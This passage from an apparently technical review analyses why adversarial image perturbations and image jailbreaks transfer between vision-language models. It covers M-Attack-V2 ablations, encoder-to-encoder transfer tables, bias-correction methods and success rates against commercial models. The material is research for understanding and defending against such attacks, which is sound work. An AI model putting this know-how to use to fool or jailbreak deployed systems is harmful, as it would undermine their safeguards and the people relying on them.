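If the reference contributes a tenth of the total variance, averaging ten source crops leaves 19% of the total, rather than the 10% that would remain with a fixed reference. Even an unlimited number of crops would leave 10%. This is a good reason to make the reference less random. M-Attack-V2 does this by transforming the reference image only mildly and adding a few similar photographs as further references. Because the objective is linear in the reference embeddings, adding these photographs is equivalent to using a weighted average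 of the embeddings as the target.

A second theorem compares how far the goal drifts under each approach. It bounds the drift from heavy reference crops by $L\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the average pixel change and $L$ is the encoder's maximum sensitivity. The bound for the similar photographs is $L\tilde\alpha + d$, where $\tilde\alpha$ is the smaller pixel change from mild transformations and $d$ is the photographs' average distance from the reference in embedding space. Both are upper limits, so the approach with the smaller bound may still drift more. The first bound is likely to be very loose, since a crop can change nearly every pixel without moving CLIP's embedding far. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating $d$ as $2(1-\cos)$, but this is the square of the distance. At a cosine of 0.8 it gives 0.40, whereas the actual distance is 0.63.

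The measured effect of M-Attack-V2 is to raise the similarity between successive gradients from near zero to about 0.2. This is roughly what averaging ten independent crops would do. If two single-crop gradients have a similarity of $s$, and $s$ reflects only their shared mean, then two averages of $K$ crops have a similarity of about

$$\frac{Ks}{1+(K-1)s}.$$

For ten crops to give 0.2, $s$ must be about 0.024, which would look like zero on a graph. At that value, the noise in a single-crop gradient is about six times as long as the mean. This estimate is rough because M-Attack-V2 also changes the references and the set of encoders.

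The same arithmetic suggests that M-Attack can succeed with gradients that barely agree because their shared direction accumulates over many steps. A single-crop gradient with $s = 0.024$ has an alignment of 0.16 with the mean. If the mean stayed the same throughout the attack, the sum of 300 such gradients would have an alignment of 0.94. In a real attack, the mean changes as the image does, and the limit on how far each pixel can change discards some of the accumulated movement, so the actual alignment must be lower.

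### Ablations on 100 image pairs

If 300 single-crop steps already average out most of the noise, averaging ten crops within each step should add little. Zhao and colleagues tested this by removing parts of M-Attack-V2 and attacking two commercial models:

| Version of M-Attack-V2 | Success on GPT-6 Luna | Success on GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 58% | 68% |
| One source crop per step | 44% | 57% |
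| One source crop per step, no extra references | 32% | 49% |
| No momentum | 46% | 70% |

Reducing the number of crops from ten to one lowered scores by 14 and 11 percentage points, and the keyword measures also fell on both models. The effect is larger than expected from the fixed-mean arithmetic, perhaps because the mean changes quickly enough to make older gradients out of date. Averaging within a step avoids that problem because all the gradients come from the same image.

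Each rate comes from only 100 image pairs, so at a success rate near 60%, sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about ten points either way. Using the same pairs for every version should make the comparisons somewhat more precise, but repeat measurements still differ. At what appear to be the same settings, the full attack succeeded on GPT-6 Astra in 60% of cases in one table and 68% in another. On GPT-6 Luna, the rates were 76% and 58%, and a third table gives 72%. This 18-point spread is larger than the apparent effect of averaging over crops.

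Varying only the number of crops is a better test of averaging, because it leaves the mean gradient at any image unchanged. As the number rose from 5 to 40, success rose from 62% to 70% on GPT-6 Astra and from 60% to 70% on GPT-6.1 Sol. On GPT-6 Luna it varied between 58% and 80% with no consistent trend, and two other commercial models were too easy to fool for a difference to show. The gains on Astra and Sol support averaging, but at eight to ten points they are again close to the sampling error.

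Zhao and colleagues also compared complete attacks on 1,000 pairs, where sampling error is much smaller. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 53% of pairs against GPT-6 Astra, 52% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 61% against GPT-6 Luna. M-Attack reached 28%, 26% and 32%, and AttackVLM no more than 3%. The improvement from M-Attack to M-Attack-V2 is therefore well established, but its cause is unclear because the two attacks differ in their crops, references, encoders and optimiser, and M-Attack-V2's perturbations are about a quarter larger on average. Averaging may itself cause the larger perturbations, since a pixel moves further when successive steps push it in the same direction.

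Momentum also averages over crops, but its effect is inconsistent. Removing it from M-Attack-V2 lowered the success rate by 12 points on GPT-6 Luna and raised it by 2 on GPT-6 Astra. When Li and colleagues added momentum to M-Attack, success rose from 78% to 91% on Gemini 2.0, fell from 29% to 20% on Claude 3.5 and barely changed on GPT-4o. With 100 images per test, some of this variation is probably noise.

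### Step budgets as a test of overfitting

Li and colleagues found that running M-Attack for another 200 steps improved results by about 10% on Gemini and Claude and brought success on GPT-4o close to 100%. If crop-based attacks overfitted their surrogates, transfer should eventually fall with more steps instead. Zhao and colleagues likewise found that M-Attack did notably worse with 100 or 200 steps than with more, while M-Attack-V2 was stable across the step counts they tried.

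This rules out a marked decline within those budgets, but it only partly tests the overfitting explanation, which predicts a decline mainly for the attack without crops. That attack, AttackVLM, succeeded too rarely for a decline to show. A better experiment would use an easier target model, such as another public encoder, and track both attacks from the first step.

On six commercial models, M-Attack-V2 did better after 100 steps than M-Attack did after 500, which Zhao and colleagues credit to its more coherent path. But M-Attack-V2 used 1,000 crop gradients per encoder (100 steps with ten crops each), while M-Attack used 500 (500 steps with one crop each). Comparing the attacks at an equal number of gradients would show whether averaging within a step is better than taking more steps.

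### A better mean with more noise

Contrastive encoders make it easier than classifiers do to separate the effect of changing the mean gradient from the effect of reducing its variance. Matching whole images involves no random draw, so the gradient has no variance over transformations. Cropping the source image adds a lot of variance, yet transfer improves enormously, so lower variance at each step cannot be why crops help. The most likely reason is that crops change the mean gradient to favour perturbations that move many different parts of the image towards the reference over those that work only on the image as a whole. Averaging over crops then helps further by reducing the noise they introduced.

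Random crops may instead help simply because their randomness keeps the attack from settling into a poor solution. Random colour changes did not help, which counts against this explanation, although they may have added much less noise than crops did. The direct test would average the gradients of many crops and check whether this average aligns better with the gradient of an encoder not used in the attack than the whole-image gradient does. Success rates on commercial models cannot replace that measurement, because they depend on both the direction of the gradient and everything that happens to the image afterwards.

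Adversarially trained CLIP encoders could also be used to test whether the bias–variance trade-off found on classifiers applies to contrastive encoders. If it does, DI should lower transfer from a CLIP encoder whose gradient already has little noise. No published test of this prediction is known, but suitable surrogates exist. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) describes a CLIP model trained on adversarial images from the start of pretraining. *Robust CLIP* (2024) fine-tunes an existing encoder on adversarial images, which takes less compute, while trying to preserve its original embeddings. Testing both would help show whether any drop in transfer comes from robustness itself or from one way of training for it.

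The test should include both source crops and DI, and its targets should be standard encoders, since robust targets may hide the effect. If crops help mainly by removing noise from the gradient, they should stop helping when the source encoder is robust, just as DI should. If they instead turn the mean gradient towards content that other encoders also detect, they could still improve transfer where DI reduces it.

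## What contrastive encoders share and what is peculiar to each

If random crops turn the gradient towards content that many encoders detect, those encoders must respond to some of the same small changes in an image. The simplest way to check this is to make perturbations using one encoder and test them on another.

### Transfer from one encoder to another

Zhao and colleagues ran this test on ten encoders, using 1,000 images, when they chose the surrogates for M-Attack-V2. Six are CLIP models, three trained by OpenAI on its own image–caption pairs and three trained on LAION, a public collection. Three are versions of DINOv2, which was trained on images without captions. The last is the CLIP-style image encoder of the vision-language model BLIP-2. In the names below, B and L give the model's size, and the number is the patch width in pixels.

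| Surrogate | OpenAI B/16 | LAION B/16 | OpenAI B/32 | LAION B/32 | OpenAI L/14 | DINOv2 L/14 | BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI B/16 | – | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 0.51 |
| LAION B/16 | 0.57 | – | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| OpenAI B/32 | 0.55 | 0.53 | – | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| LAION B/32 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.58 | – | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| OpenAI L/14 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.24 | – | 0.12 | 0.48 |
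| DINOv2 B/14 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| DINOv2 L/14 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.26 | – | 0.42 |

Zhao and colleagues do not define the score. It is most likely the cosine similarity between the perturbed image and the reference image in the target encoder's embedding space, because their attack raises that similarity on the surrogate. A score of 0.57 therefore does not mean 57% of the attacks succeeded.

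Scores are safest to compare within a column, where the target encoder stays the same. Encoders can give unrelated photographs quite different similarities, and the comparison has no baseline for clean images. For example, DINOv2 L/14 scores 0.31 against OpenAI's CLIP B/16, while CLIP B/16 scores only 0.13 against DINOv2 L/14. CLIP may give any two photographs a higher similarity than DINOv2 does, which could explain the gap without one-way transfer.

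In the table, attacks still usually transfer best between models of the same family. Against DINOv2 L/14, DINOv2 B/14 scores 0.51, while the CLIP surrogates score between 0.09 and 0.15. Against most CLIP targets, the best surrogates are other CLIP models. There are exceptions, such as the smallest DINOv2 model, which scores 0.45 against LAION's B/16, higher than OpenAI's L/14 does.

### Training data, objective and architecture

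Encoders could share weaknesses because they have similar training data, the same training task, or similar designs. Some pairs in the table differ in only one of these.

OpenAI's B/16 and LAION's B/16 have the same design and objective but different training data, and so do the two B/32 models. Transfer within these pairs is high, at 0.49 to 0.58. In three of the four columns for these models, the top score comes from the encoder that differs only in its training data. The difference in data is mild, however, because both datasets consist of captioned images from the web.

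B/16 and B/32 models from the same source share their data and objective but differ in patch width. Transfer between them is stronger from 32-pixel to 16-pixel patches, with scores of 0.55 and 0.61, than in the other direction, with scores of 0.37 and 0.34. No surrogate with smaller patches does much better than DINOv2 against the B/32 models. An encoder with large patches may respond weakly to the fine patterns that work on encoders with small patches, but nobody seems to have tested this.

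Zhao and colleagues conclude that transfer between patch sizes is the hardest kind. That holds for the B/32 targets but not for the B/16 ones. The effect is also inflated in their averages for 14-pixel targets, which include three DINOv2 models. OpenAI's B/32 averages 0.28 against 14-pixel targets, but 0.42 without the DINOv2 models.

No pair of encoders differs only in training objective. OpenAI's L/14 and DINOv2 L/14 have the same size and patch width, but they differ in both objective and training data, so either difference could explain why so little transfers from one to the other.

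*As Firm As Their Foundations* (2024) compared surrogate encoders with the same architecture and found that those trained to classify images were much worse surrogates than those trained to match images with text. However, further training on ImageNet made CLIP encoders even better surrogates, so learning to classify does not in itself remove the weaknesses that transfer. The targets were built on CLIP, which gave CLIP surrogates an advantage. The results suggest that supervised classifiers share fewer vulnerable directions with CLIP than CLIP models share with each other, but this comparison, too, can't show how much of the difference comes from the training objective.

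Some theoretical work supports the idea that similar data leads models to share vulnerabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) proves that classifiers that are accurate on similar data often have an adversarial direction in common, however they were trained. The proofs cover only linear classifiers and two-layer networks, and they establish that a shared direction exists, not that an attack on one model will find it.

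A plain attack can transfer poorly even between encoders that share training data and an objective. In *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested four of OpenAI's CLIP encoders, two vision transformers and two convolutional networks. With pixel changes of at most 1/255, each encoder kept most of its accuracy on adversarial images made using the other three. They call this a form of robustness, but it could equally be that the attacks failed to transfer at a limit sixteen times smaller than usual.

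A shared architecture doesn't guarantee transfer either. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares four question-answering systems that differ only in their image encoder: one uses standard CLIP and three use robust versions of it. A plain attack made on standard CLIP succeeded on 35.0% of images against its own system and on at most 0.6% against the other three. Robust encoders are harder to fool in general, but attacks transferred better among them, so adversarial training seems to have changed which perturbation directions are effective as well as reducing their effect.

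Changing several factors at once also reduces transfer a lot, even between encoders trained on images and text. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on multimodal agents, reports success rates of 82% on a CLIP encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP and 45% on SigLIP. These figures are rounded and preliminary, but they suggest that some of the attack's effect was specific to CLIP.

### Similar representations and similar gradients

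Encoders can represent images in similar ways without having similar gradients. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, compared representations using centred kernel alignment (CKA). Take $n$ images, subtract the average embedding, and let $K_1$ hold the inner products between every pair of images in the first encoder and $K_2$ those in the second. Then

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\langle K_1, K_2\rangle}{\|K_1\|\,\|K_2\|},$$

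which is the cosine similarity between the two tables of inner products. It is high when both encoders place the same images close together and the same images far apart. The encoders' coordinates need not match, and neither do their numbers of dimensions.

Nie and colleagues used 1,000 captioned photographs to compare two CLIP surrogates with the image encoders of two open vision-language models. The last layers were not always the most similar, although most attacks use only the last layer. They therefore designed an attack that matches several late layers at once.

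This is useful evidence of shared content, but CKA measures how similarly encoders arrange ordinary photographs. An adversarial perturbation moves an image in a direction in which ordinary photographs rarely vary, so two encoders could arrange every photograph the same way yet respond differently to the perturbation. Comparing gradients or testing transfer is necessary to find out whether they share weaknesses.

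### Estimating the surrogate-specific part

Yu, Cao and colleagues compared gradients in *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction*. They used two CLIP encoders, one a vision transformer and the other convolutional, and two related models, ALBEF and TCL, which combine image and text more closely.

One experiment used CLIP's vision transformer as the surrogate to make perturbations on a real photograph, on random noise and on the average of all images in the dataset, then added each perturbation to the real photograph. Relative to their success on the surrogate, the perturbations made on noise or the average image transferred much worse to ALBEF and TCL, but the drop was smaller on the convolutional CLIP encoder.

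The gradient cosines followed the same pattern. Gradients from the real photograph aligned better with those of ALBEF and TCL than gradients from the two inputs without clear content did. The gradients from those two inputs aligned better with the convolutional CLIP encoder's gradients than with ALBEF's or TCL's. Part of what fools CLIP evidently doesn't depend on what the picture shows. Yu and colleagues call this part surrogate-specific, but it transfers fairly well to another CLIP encoder, so some of it seems common to the whole CLIP family.

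Their attack estimates this part and subtracts it. It starts from the average image, with fresh noise at each step, and builds a reference perturbation that lowers the similarity to the caption. A second term keeps this perturbation from having the same effect on the embedding as the main one. The attack then adds the reference perturbation to the real photograph and computes the gradient $g_r$ there. With $g_m$ for the gradient at the main perturbation, the corrected direction is

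$$d = g_m - \beta\,\frac{\max(g_m^\top g_r,\,0)}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r .$$

At $\beta = 1$, the correction removes the entire component of $g_m$ along $g_r$. It does nothing if the two gradients point in opposing directions. The attack adds $d$ to the uncorrected gradient at the current adversarial image and takes the sign of the sum, so some of the unwanted component always remains.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, the plain gradient is $(1, 2)$ and only the first component is shared. If $g_r$ points along the private axis and $\beta = 0.9$, the corrected direction is $(1, 0.2)$. Adding the uncorrected gradient gives $(2, 2.2)$, which raises the alignment with the shared direction from 0.45 to 0.67.

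The paper's theorem gives a narrower explanation, predicting that the correction helps only when $g_r$ points partly against the target model's gradient. If $g_r$ were purely private, it would be at right angles to that gradient, and the theorem would predict no gain. But the theorem leaves out the sign operation. Because that operation fixes the size of each step, removing a useless component leaves more of the step for the useful one.

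### What the correction gains

Yu and colleagues varied $\beta$ in attacks made on ALBEF. An attack succeeds if the model ranked the right caption first for an image before the attack but no longer does. The attack also changes one word of the caption.

| Correction strength $\beta$ | TCL | CLIP vision transformer | CLIP convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 93.3% | 56.9% | 59.3% |
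| 0.5 | 92.3% | 61.1% | 64.6% |
| 0.8 | 91.3% | 66.5% | 67.1% |
| 0.9 | 91.9% | 70.1% | 70.9% |
| 1.0 | 89.5% | 63.9% | 66.9% |
| 1.5 | 88.7% | 61.6% | 64.5% |

The correction raises success on both CLIP encoders and slightly lowers it on TCL, which has a similar design to ALBEF. One would expect this if $g_r$ contains directions that ALBEF and TCL share but CLIP doesn't. The comparison with $\beta = 0$ is fair because the attack otherwise stays the same.

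The size of the gain is less certain. Success on CLIP's vision transformer falls by six percentage points when $\beta$ goes from 0.9 to 1.0, a surprisingly large drop for such a small change. The neighbouring settings suggest a gain of about 7 to 10 points rather than the 13 at the peak. The figures for TCL are doubtful too, because what appears to be the same attack scores 91.9% here but 97.7% in the paper's main results.

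Yu and colleagues also measured whether the change in the perturbation pointed along each target model's gradient. The average cosine was 0.0082 for TCL and about 0.001 for the two CLIP encoders. The cosine between two random directions in an image of 150,528 values typically has a magnitude of about 0.0026. A small positive average over many images can still be real, but it only weakly supports the claim that the correction turns the attack towards the target. The test also compares the main perturbation with the final one, which differ in more than the correction. That may be why TCL gained the most in this test and lost slightly in the other.

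### Whether augmentation removes the same part

Several of the attacks Yu and colleagues compared against already augment the image. *On Success and Simplicity: A Second Look at Transferable Vision-Language Attack Pipeline* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes SGA as rescaling the image and adding Gaussian noise, and GLEAM as transforming both the whole image and parts of it. When attacks crafted on ALBEF were tested on CLIP's vision transformer, SGA succeeded on 37.1% of images and GLEAM on 66.9%. Yu and colleagues' attack succeeded on 56.9% without its correction and 70.1% with it.

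Correction can therefore match or beat augmentation, but these success rates don't show whether the two remove the same thing. The attacks differ in other ways, and changing the text alone succeeded on 29.6% of images. Yu and colleagues did not add their correction to an augmented attack.

That combination would be the most informative test. If correction still helped an attack that averages over many transformed copies, averaging must have left some private directions in place. If correction didn't help, augmentation had probably already removed them. A less compute-intensive test would be to measure how closely $g_r$ aligns with the plain gradient and with the average augmented gradient. Some overlap may well remain, since private patterns can survive resizing and shifting.

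### More views or more encoders

Using several encoders changes something that transforming the image for one encoder cannot. Suppose the gradient from encoder $i$ and random view $k$ is

$$g_{ik} = s + f + p_i + n_{ik}.$$

Here $s$ is shared with the target model, and $f$ is common to all the surrogates but useless against the target. The part $p_i$ is peculiar to one encoder but survives every transformation, and $n_{ik}$ changes with each view. Let $F$, $P$ and $N$ be the average squared lengths of the three unwanted parts. If the parts are at right angles and the $p_i$ and $n_{ik}$ are independent with a mean of zero, averaging over $M$ encoders with $K$ views each leaves an unwanted part with an average squared length of

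$$F + \frac{P}{M} + \frac{N}{MK}.$$

Adding views reduces only the last term, while adding encoders reduces the last two. So for the same total number of gradients, using more encoders is better, provided they are equally good surrogates. Neither method reduces $F$, which includes whatever is peculiar to CLIP if all the surrogates are CLIP models.

For example, let $s$ have length 1, with $F = 1$, $P = 2$ and $N = 20$. One encoder with unlimited views reaches an alignment of 0.50. Three encoders with ten views each reach 0.55, but adding more encoders from the same family cannot raise the alignment above 0.71.

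Nie and colleagues varied the number of crops per step and the number of encoders, but never together. With three CLIP encoders, average success on six commercial models rose from 71.7% with three crops per step to 81.4% with ten. Using fewer encoders lowered it, to 60.0% with one. If that single encoder also used ten crops, as seems likely, the two tests allow a rough comparison at similar numbers of gradients per step. Three encoders with three crops each reached 71.7% with nine gradients, while one encoder with ten crops reached 60.0% with ten.

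This favours varying the encoder and suggests that averaging over ten crops leaves much that is specific to the encoder. However, the single encoder may have been a weak surrogate, and because the encoders differ in size, the same number of gradients can take different amounts of computation. A full test would try every combination of encoder count and crop count, and repeat each with different encoders.

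Adding an encoder seems to help more when it differs from the others. In Nie and colleagues' experiments, a fourth CLIP encoder raised the average by only 0.8 percentage points. When Zhao and colleagues added two non-CLIP encoders (DINOv2 and the encoder of a small vision-language model) to M-Attack-V2, success on three GPT-6 models rose by 7 to 14 points. The two studies used different attacks and target models, and the second result comes from only 100 image pairs, but the difference in gains is what the formula predicts if CLIP encoders share unwanted directions.

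Two encoders can thus be useful together as surrogates even when attacks transfer poorly between them. Attacks transfer poorly between DINOv2 and CLIP, but using both can make an attack rely less on what is peculiar to either. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* reports a similar effect with whole vision-language models as surrogates. Against GPT-4o, attacks made on Qwen-VL alone succeeded 13% of the time and attacks made on LLaVA alone 16%, but attacks made on both succeeded 41% of the time. Adding two more models raised this only to 45%.

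Some methods fall between augmentation and a fixed set of encoders. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) draws a few encoders from a large pool of CLIP models at each step, so the surrogate changes during the attack much as the image does under augmentation. Nie and colleagues use dropout, which switches off random parts of each encoder. Removing it lowered their average success from 81.4% to 71.2%, but three other dropout schedules reached only 72.7% to 75.8%, so most of the gain depends on one schedule. Dropout keeps the encoder's trained weights, so like augmentation it cannot introduce what a separately trained encoder would have learned differently.

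## When a language model reads the encoder's output

A vision-language model's answer depends on its connector and language model as well as its encoder. Let $Z = f(x)$ be the encoder's patch vectors for image $x$, and let $H = M(Z)$ be what the connector $M$ passes on. For a question $q$, let $\ell_q(H)$ be the language model's loss on a given answer. By the chain rule, the gradient over the pixels is

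$$\nabla_x \ell_q = J_f^\top\, J_M^\top\, \nabla_H\, \ell_q(H),$$

where $J_f$ and $J_M$ are the Jacobians of the encoder and the connector. An attack on a separate encoder has only that encoder's version of $J_f$. It replaces the other two factors with a direction towards or away from a reference embedding. Input augmentation averages this over many views of the image, but none of those views contains any information about the target's connector or language model.

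The connector between the encoder and the language model stretches some directions of the encoder's output and shrinks others, so a large change in the embedding may barely affect the answer. Many attacks also match the embedding of the whole image, whereas LLaVA's connector receives the separate patch vectors. *Grounding-Driven Attack* therefore splits transfer into two steps. The perturbation has to change the output of the target model's encoder, and that change has to alter what the language model writes.

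### Which patches matter to each model

The study attributes uneven transfer to visual grounding, meaning which parts of the image a model's output depends on. To compare two models, it scored every patch by its importance to each model, took the top fifth for each, and divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. Two random sets of that size would give about 0.11.

| Importance maps compared | Overlap of the top fifth | Rank correlation |
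|---|---|---|
| SigLIP and CLIP L/14 | 0.156 | 0.157 |
| SigLIP and CLIP B/16 | 0.095 | −0.067 |
| LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP L/14 | 0.112 | 0.032 |
| LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP B/16 | 0.109 | 0.024 |
| SigLIP and a caption-based map | 0.164 | 0.206 |
| LLaVA-1.5 and a caption-based map | 0.223 | 0.325 |

LLaVA-1.5 contains a CLIP encoder with 14-pixel patches, but LLaVA's attention map agrees with CLIP L/14's no better than chance. One reason may be that the maps measure different things, since CLIP's attention gathers a summary of the image, while a language model's attention selects patches as it generates text. The caption-based map, which marks the patches that most affect CLIP's similarity between the image and its caption, shares about 36% of its top patches with LLaVA's map, compared with 20% by chance.

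The study then examined VT-Attack, an earlier attack that disrupts the encoder's patch vectors. The patches it changed most had an overlap of only 0.130 with the caption-relevant ones, and it reached just 41% of the caption-relevant patches. The study concludes that much of the change such attacks make is wasted on background that other models ignore. It also found that hiding caption-relevant patches removed more of the caption's content words than hiding random patches, which is expected because a model can't mention an object it can no longer detect.

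An attack that concentrates on the caption-relevant patches transferred better than VT-Attack. With CLIP L/14 as the surrogate, it succeeded on 55.4% of images against LLaVA (46.0% for VT-Attack), 39.0% against Qwen2.5-VL (31.4%) and 41.2% against InternVL3 (31.6%). The comparison is not quite fair, because the new attack keeps the average pixel limit the same but raises it in the chosen regions. If those regions covered a fifth of the image, their pixels could change by about four times the usual limit. Some of the gain may come from these larger changes rather than better grounding.

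PatchOut, a method designed for classifiers, randomly leaves out patches when it computes the update. Adding it to another transfer method lowered the success rate on all three models, from 22.6% to 17.6% on LLaVA, from 22.6% to 19.0% on Qwen2.5-VL and from 18.8% to 13.4% on InternVL3. According to the study, this happens because a language model can draw on many patches that carry the same content, so an attack has to change most of them. Random variation evidently doesn't help if it makes the perturbation sparser. The study also used DI against commercial models, but always together with three surrogates, so those results do not show what DI contributed.

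### Images optimised through the whole model

An attacker with full access to a vision-language model can use all three factors of the gradient to make an image that controls the output directly. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, tested whether such images transfer between models. They used more than 40 open models, 18 of which they built. Each image was a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to help with harmful requests, and had to work for many requests.

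In attacks on 30 models, one at a time, the image always worked on the attacked model and almost never on any other, even when the two models shared an encoder or a language model. Images made against eight models at once worked on all eight and took no more steps to make than an image made against one model, but they still failed on every model outside the group.

Attacks transferred only between closely related models. When two models started from identical weights and one trained on additional data, an image made on one model raised the other's score for harmful and helpful answers from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the attacked model. Further training on the same data gradually removed the effect. An image made on a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack.

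Results from another pair of models suggest that the connector may affect transfer. Some developers train the connector alone before training it with the language model (two-stage training), while others train both together from the start (one-stage training). Adversarial images did not transfer from a one-stage model to its two-stage counterpart, although both began with the same weights. Schaeffer and colleagues note that the extra stage amounts to starting the connector from different values. Attacking eight models closely related to the two-stage model did not improve transfer to it, though the same approach worked almost perfectly on the other targets.

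Schaeffer and colleagues also suggest that the attack has too much freedom. Their images had 786,432 adjustable values, and eight models may be far too few to rule out images that work only on those eight, which is a form of the overfitting explanation. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) supports this explanation, reporting that unconstrained images failed on other models while constrained ones averaged 72% and 58% success on two sets of requests. At least some of the target models were newer versions of the surrogate, which may have made transfer easier. Schaeffer and colleagues did not have the computing power to try more sophisticated attacks, so their results do not show whether input augmentation would have helped.

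### Sharp losses and fine detail

Lin, Paren and colleagues (2025) studied why such images fail to transfer in *FORCE*. They made jailbreak images on LLaVA-1.5 and plotted the loss around them. Small changes to the pixels or the model's weights were enough to make an image fail, as the flatness explanation would predict for images that transfer badly.

They also removed one band of spatial frequencies at a time from the image. After 150 to 250 steps, the attack depended mostly on coarse patterns. With more steps, it relied increasingly on fine detail, and by step 750, removing a single high-frequency band could make it fail. This resembles the way a network can learn general patterns early in training and peculiarities later. But these measurements were on LLaVA-1.5 itself. Testing the images from each stage on other models would show whether transfer also declines.

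Lin and colleagues report higher transfer rates than Schaeffer and colleagues. A single image succeeded on 26% to 53% of requests against three open models with connectors. However, their main tables give no rate for an ordinary image, and some of those models may comply with many of the requests even without an attack. The same attack succeeded on 1% of requests against each of two other open models and on 0% to 1% against Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.

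Sharpness is probably not the main obstacle. Lin and colleagues designed a version of the attack that finds flatter regions and relies less on fine detail. Even with 100 images to try for each request, this version raised the success rate on the commercial models by no more than three percentage points.

### Inputs and internal representations

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) offer a broader explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*. They argue that attacks on a model's input can transfer, but attacks on its internal representations transfer only if the models' representations are aligned.

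Their mathematical example uses two networks that compute the same function in different internal coordinates. The first has representation $\phi(x)$ and output $w^\top\phi(x)$. The second has representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and output weights $Q^\top w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two outputs are identical for every image, so any change to the pixels changes both outputs equally. Adding a vector $d$ to the internal representation, however, changes the first output by $w^\top d$ and the second by $w^\top Q d$.

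If $Q$ is a random rotation in $n$ dimensions and $d$ is the best choice for the first network, its effect on the second is as likely to be harmful as helpful. This effect is typically $1/\sqrt n$ as large as the effect on the first. For $n = 5{,}120$, the width of the connector's output in one version of LLaVA, that is about 1.4%.

The experiments follow the same pattern. Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seed. Image perturbations transferred well between them, but perturbations of later layers mostly did not. Learned vectors placed before the text transferred poorly between independently developed language models but well between fine-tuned copies of one model. Text attacks on vision-language models also often transferred, but their success ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the target.

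They then compared the representations of images inside vision-language models. Just after the connector, no pair of models had similar representations. By the language model's final layer, the representations were similar again in models built on the same language model. When Gupta and colleagues optimised a perturbation at the connector's output and inserted it at the same place in other models, it did transfer. This is good evidence that the connector is a major obstacle to transfer, although an attacker who can only supply an image could not do this.

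They conclude that an image behaves like a change to the language model's internal state. This is less convincing as a general rule, because a perturbed image is still an input, and the theorem would guarantee transfer if two vision-language models computed the same function. Attacks on CLIP also alter only pixels, yet they often change the descriptions that commercial models give.

The attack's goal seems to matter more for transfer than where the perturbation enters. Developers train every connector to pass on what a picture depicts, so a perturbation that makes an encoder's output resemble its output for a different picture can work through many connectors. But an image optimised to control one model's output can depend on the particular vectors its connector produces, which other connectors aren't trained to produce.

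If an image is optimised through one whole model, averaging over crops would still leave that model's connector in every gradient. Only adding models with other connectors could reduce that connector's influence.

### The same image with different questions

The gradient also depends on the question $q$, so an image that works with one question may fail with another. Transfer across prompts means the image keeps working when the user's text changes. This differs from transfer across models because the model can stay the same.

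A natural approach is to add up the loss over several questions,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ell_{q_i}\big(M(f(x+\delta))\big),$$

which applies the idea behind input augmentation to the text. CroPA, the attack that introduced the problem, goes further by altering the questions during optimisation to make the image's task harder. *Revisiting CroPA* reproduced the original results. Adding questions improved transfer across prompts, but the gains soon levelled off, and the simple sum never caught up with CroPA. Transfer to other models remained limited.

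Varying the questions can remove an adversarial image's dependence on any one of them, but every gradient still comes from the same model. *Attention Hijacking* (2026) found that images worked with more questions when they kept the language model's attention on the image instead of the text. This approach may have a similar limit, because the paper cautions that another architecture may not preserve that attention pattern.

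### Differences between commercial models

Zhao and colleagues tested the same attack, M-Attack-V2, on six commercial models. In tests on 100 image pairs, it succeeded on 60% against GPT-6 Astra, 61% against GPT-6.1 Sol and 76% against GPT-6 Luna, but on 95% against Gemini 3.8 Flash, 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 98% against Grok 4.7. The augmentation was the same for all six, so it cannot explain these differences by itself.

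The gaps also depend on how much the image may change. These are the success rates from a separate experiment with three pixel limits:

| Target | Usual limit | Half the limit | A quarter of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 44% | 13% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64% | 51% | 20% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 58% | 49% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 94% | 69% | 20% |
| Grok 4.7 | 100% | 98% | 57% |

Gemini looks almost as easy to fool as Grok at the usual limit, but it is no easier to fool than GPT-6.1 Sol at a quarter of that limit. Ranking targets at a single limit is therefore a poor way to judge how similar their encoders are to the surrogates.

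Tests on older models show how much the choice of surrogate matters. Zhao and colleagues attacked three of them using different pairs of encoders:

| Surrogates | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP encoders, 32-pixel patches | 79% | 70% | 59% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 16-pixel patches | 96% | 16% | 91% |
| Two CLIP encoders, 14-pixel patches | 94% | 6% | 92% |
| Two DINOv2 encoders, 14-pixel patches | 91% | 5% | 81% |

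The pairs with 32-pixel and 16-pixel patches each contain one OpenAI and one LAION model of the same size, so patch width is the main difference between them. Going from 32-pixel to 16-pixel patches lowered success on Claude 3.7 from 70% to 16% but raised it on the other two models. None of the explanations for augmentation predicts such a reversal without some knowledge of the target. DINOv2 was trained without captions, so whatever it shares with the encoders of GPT-4o and Gemini does not depend on contrastive training with text.

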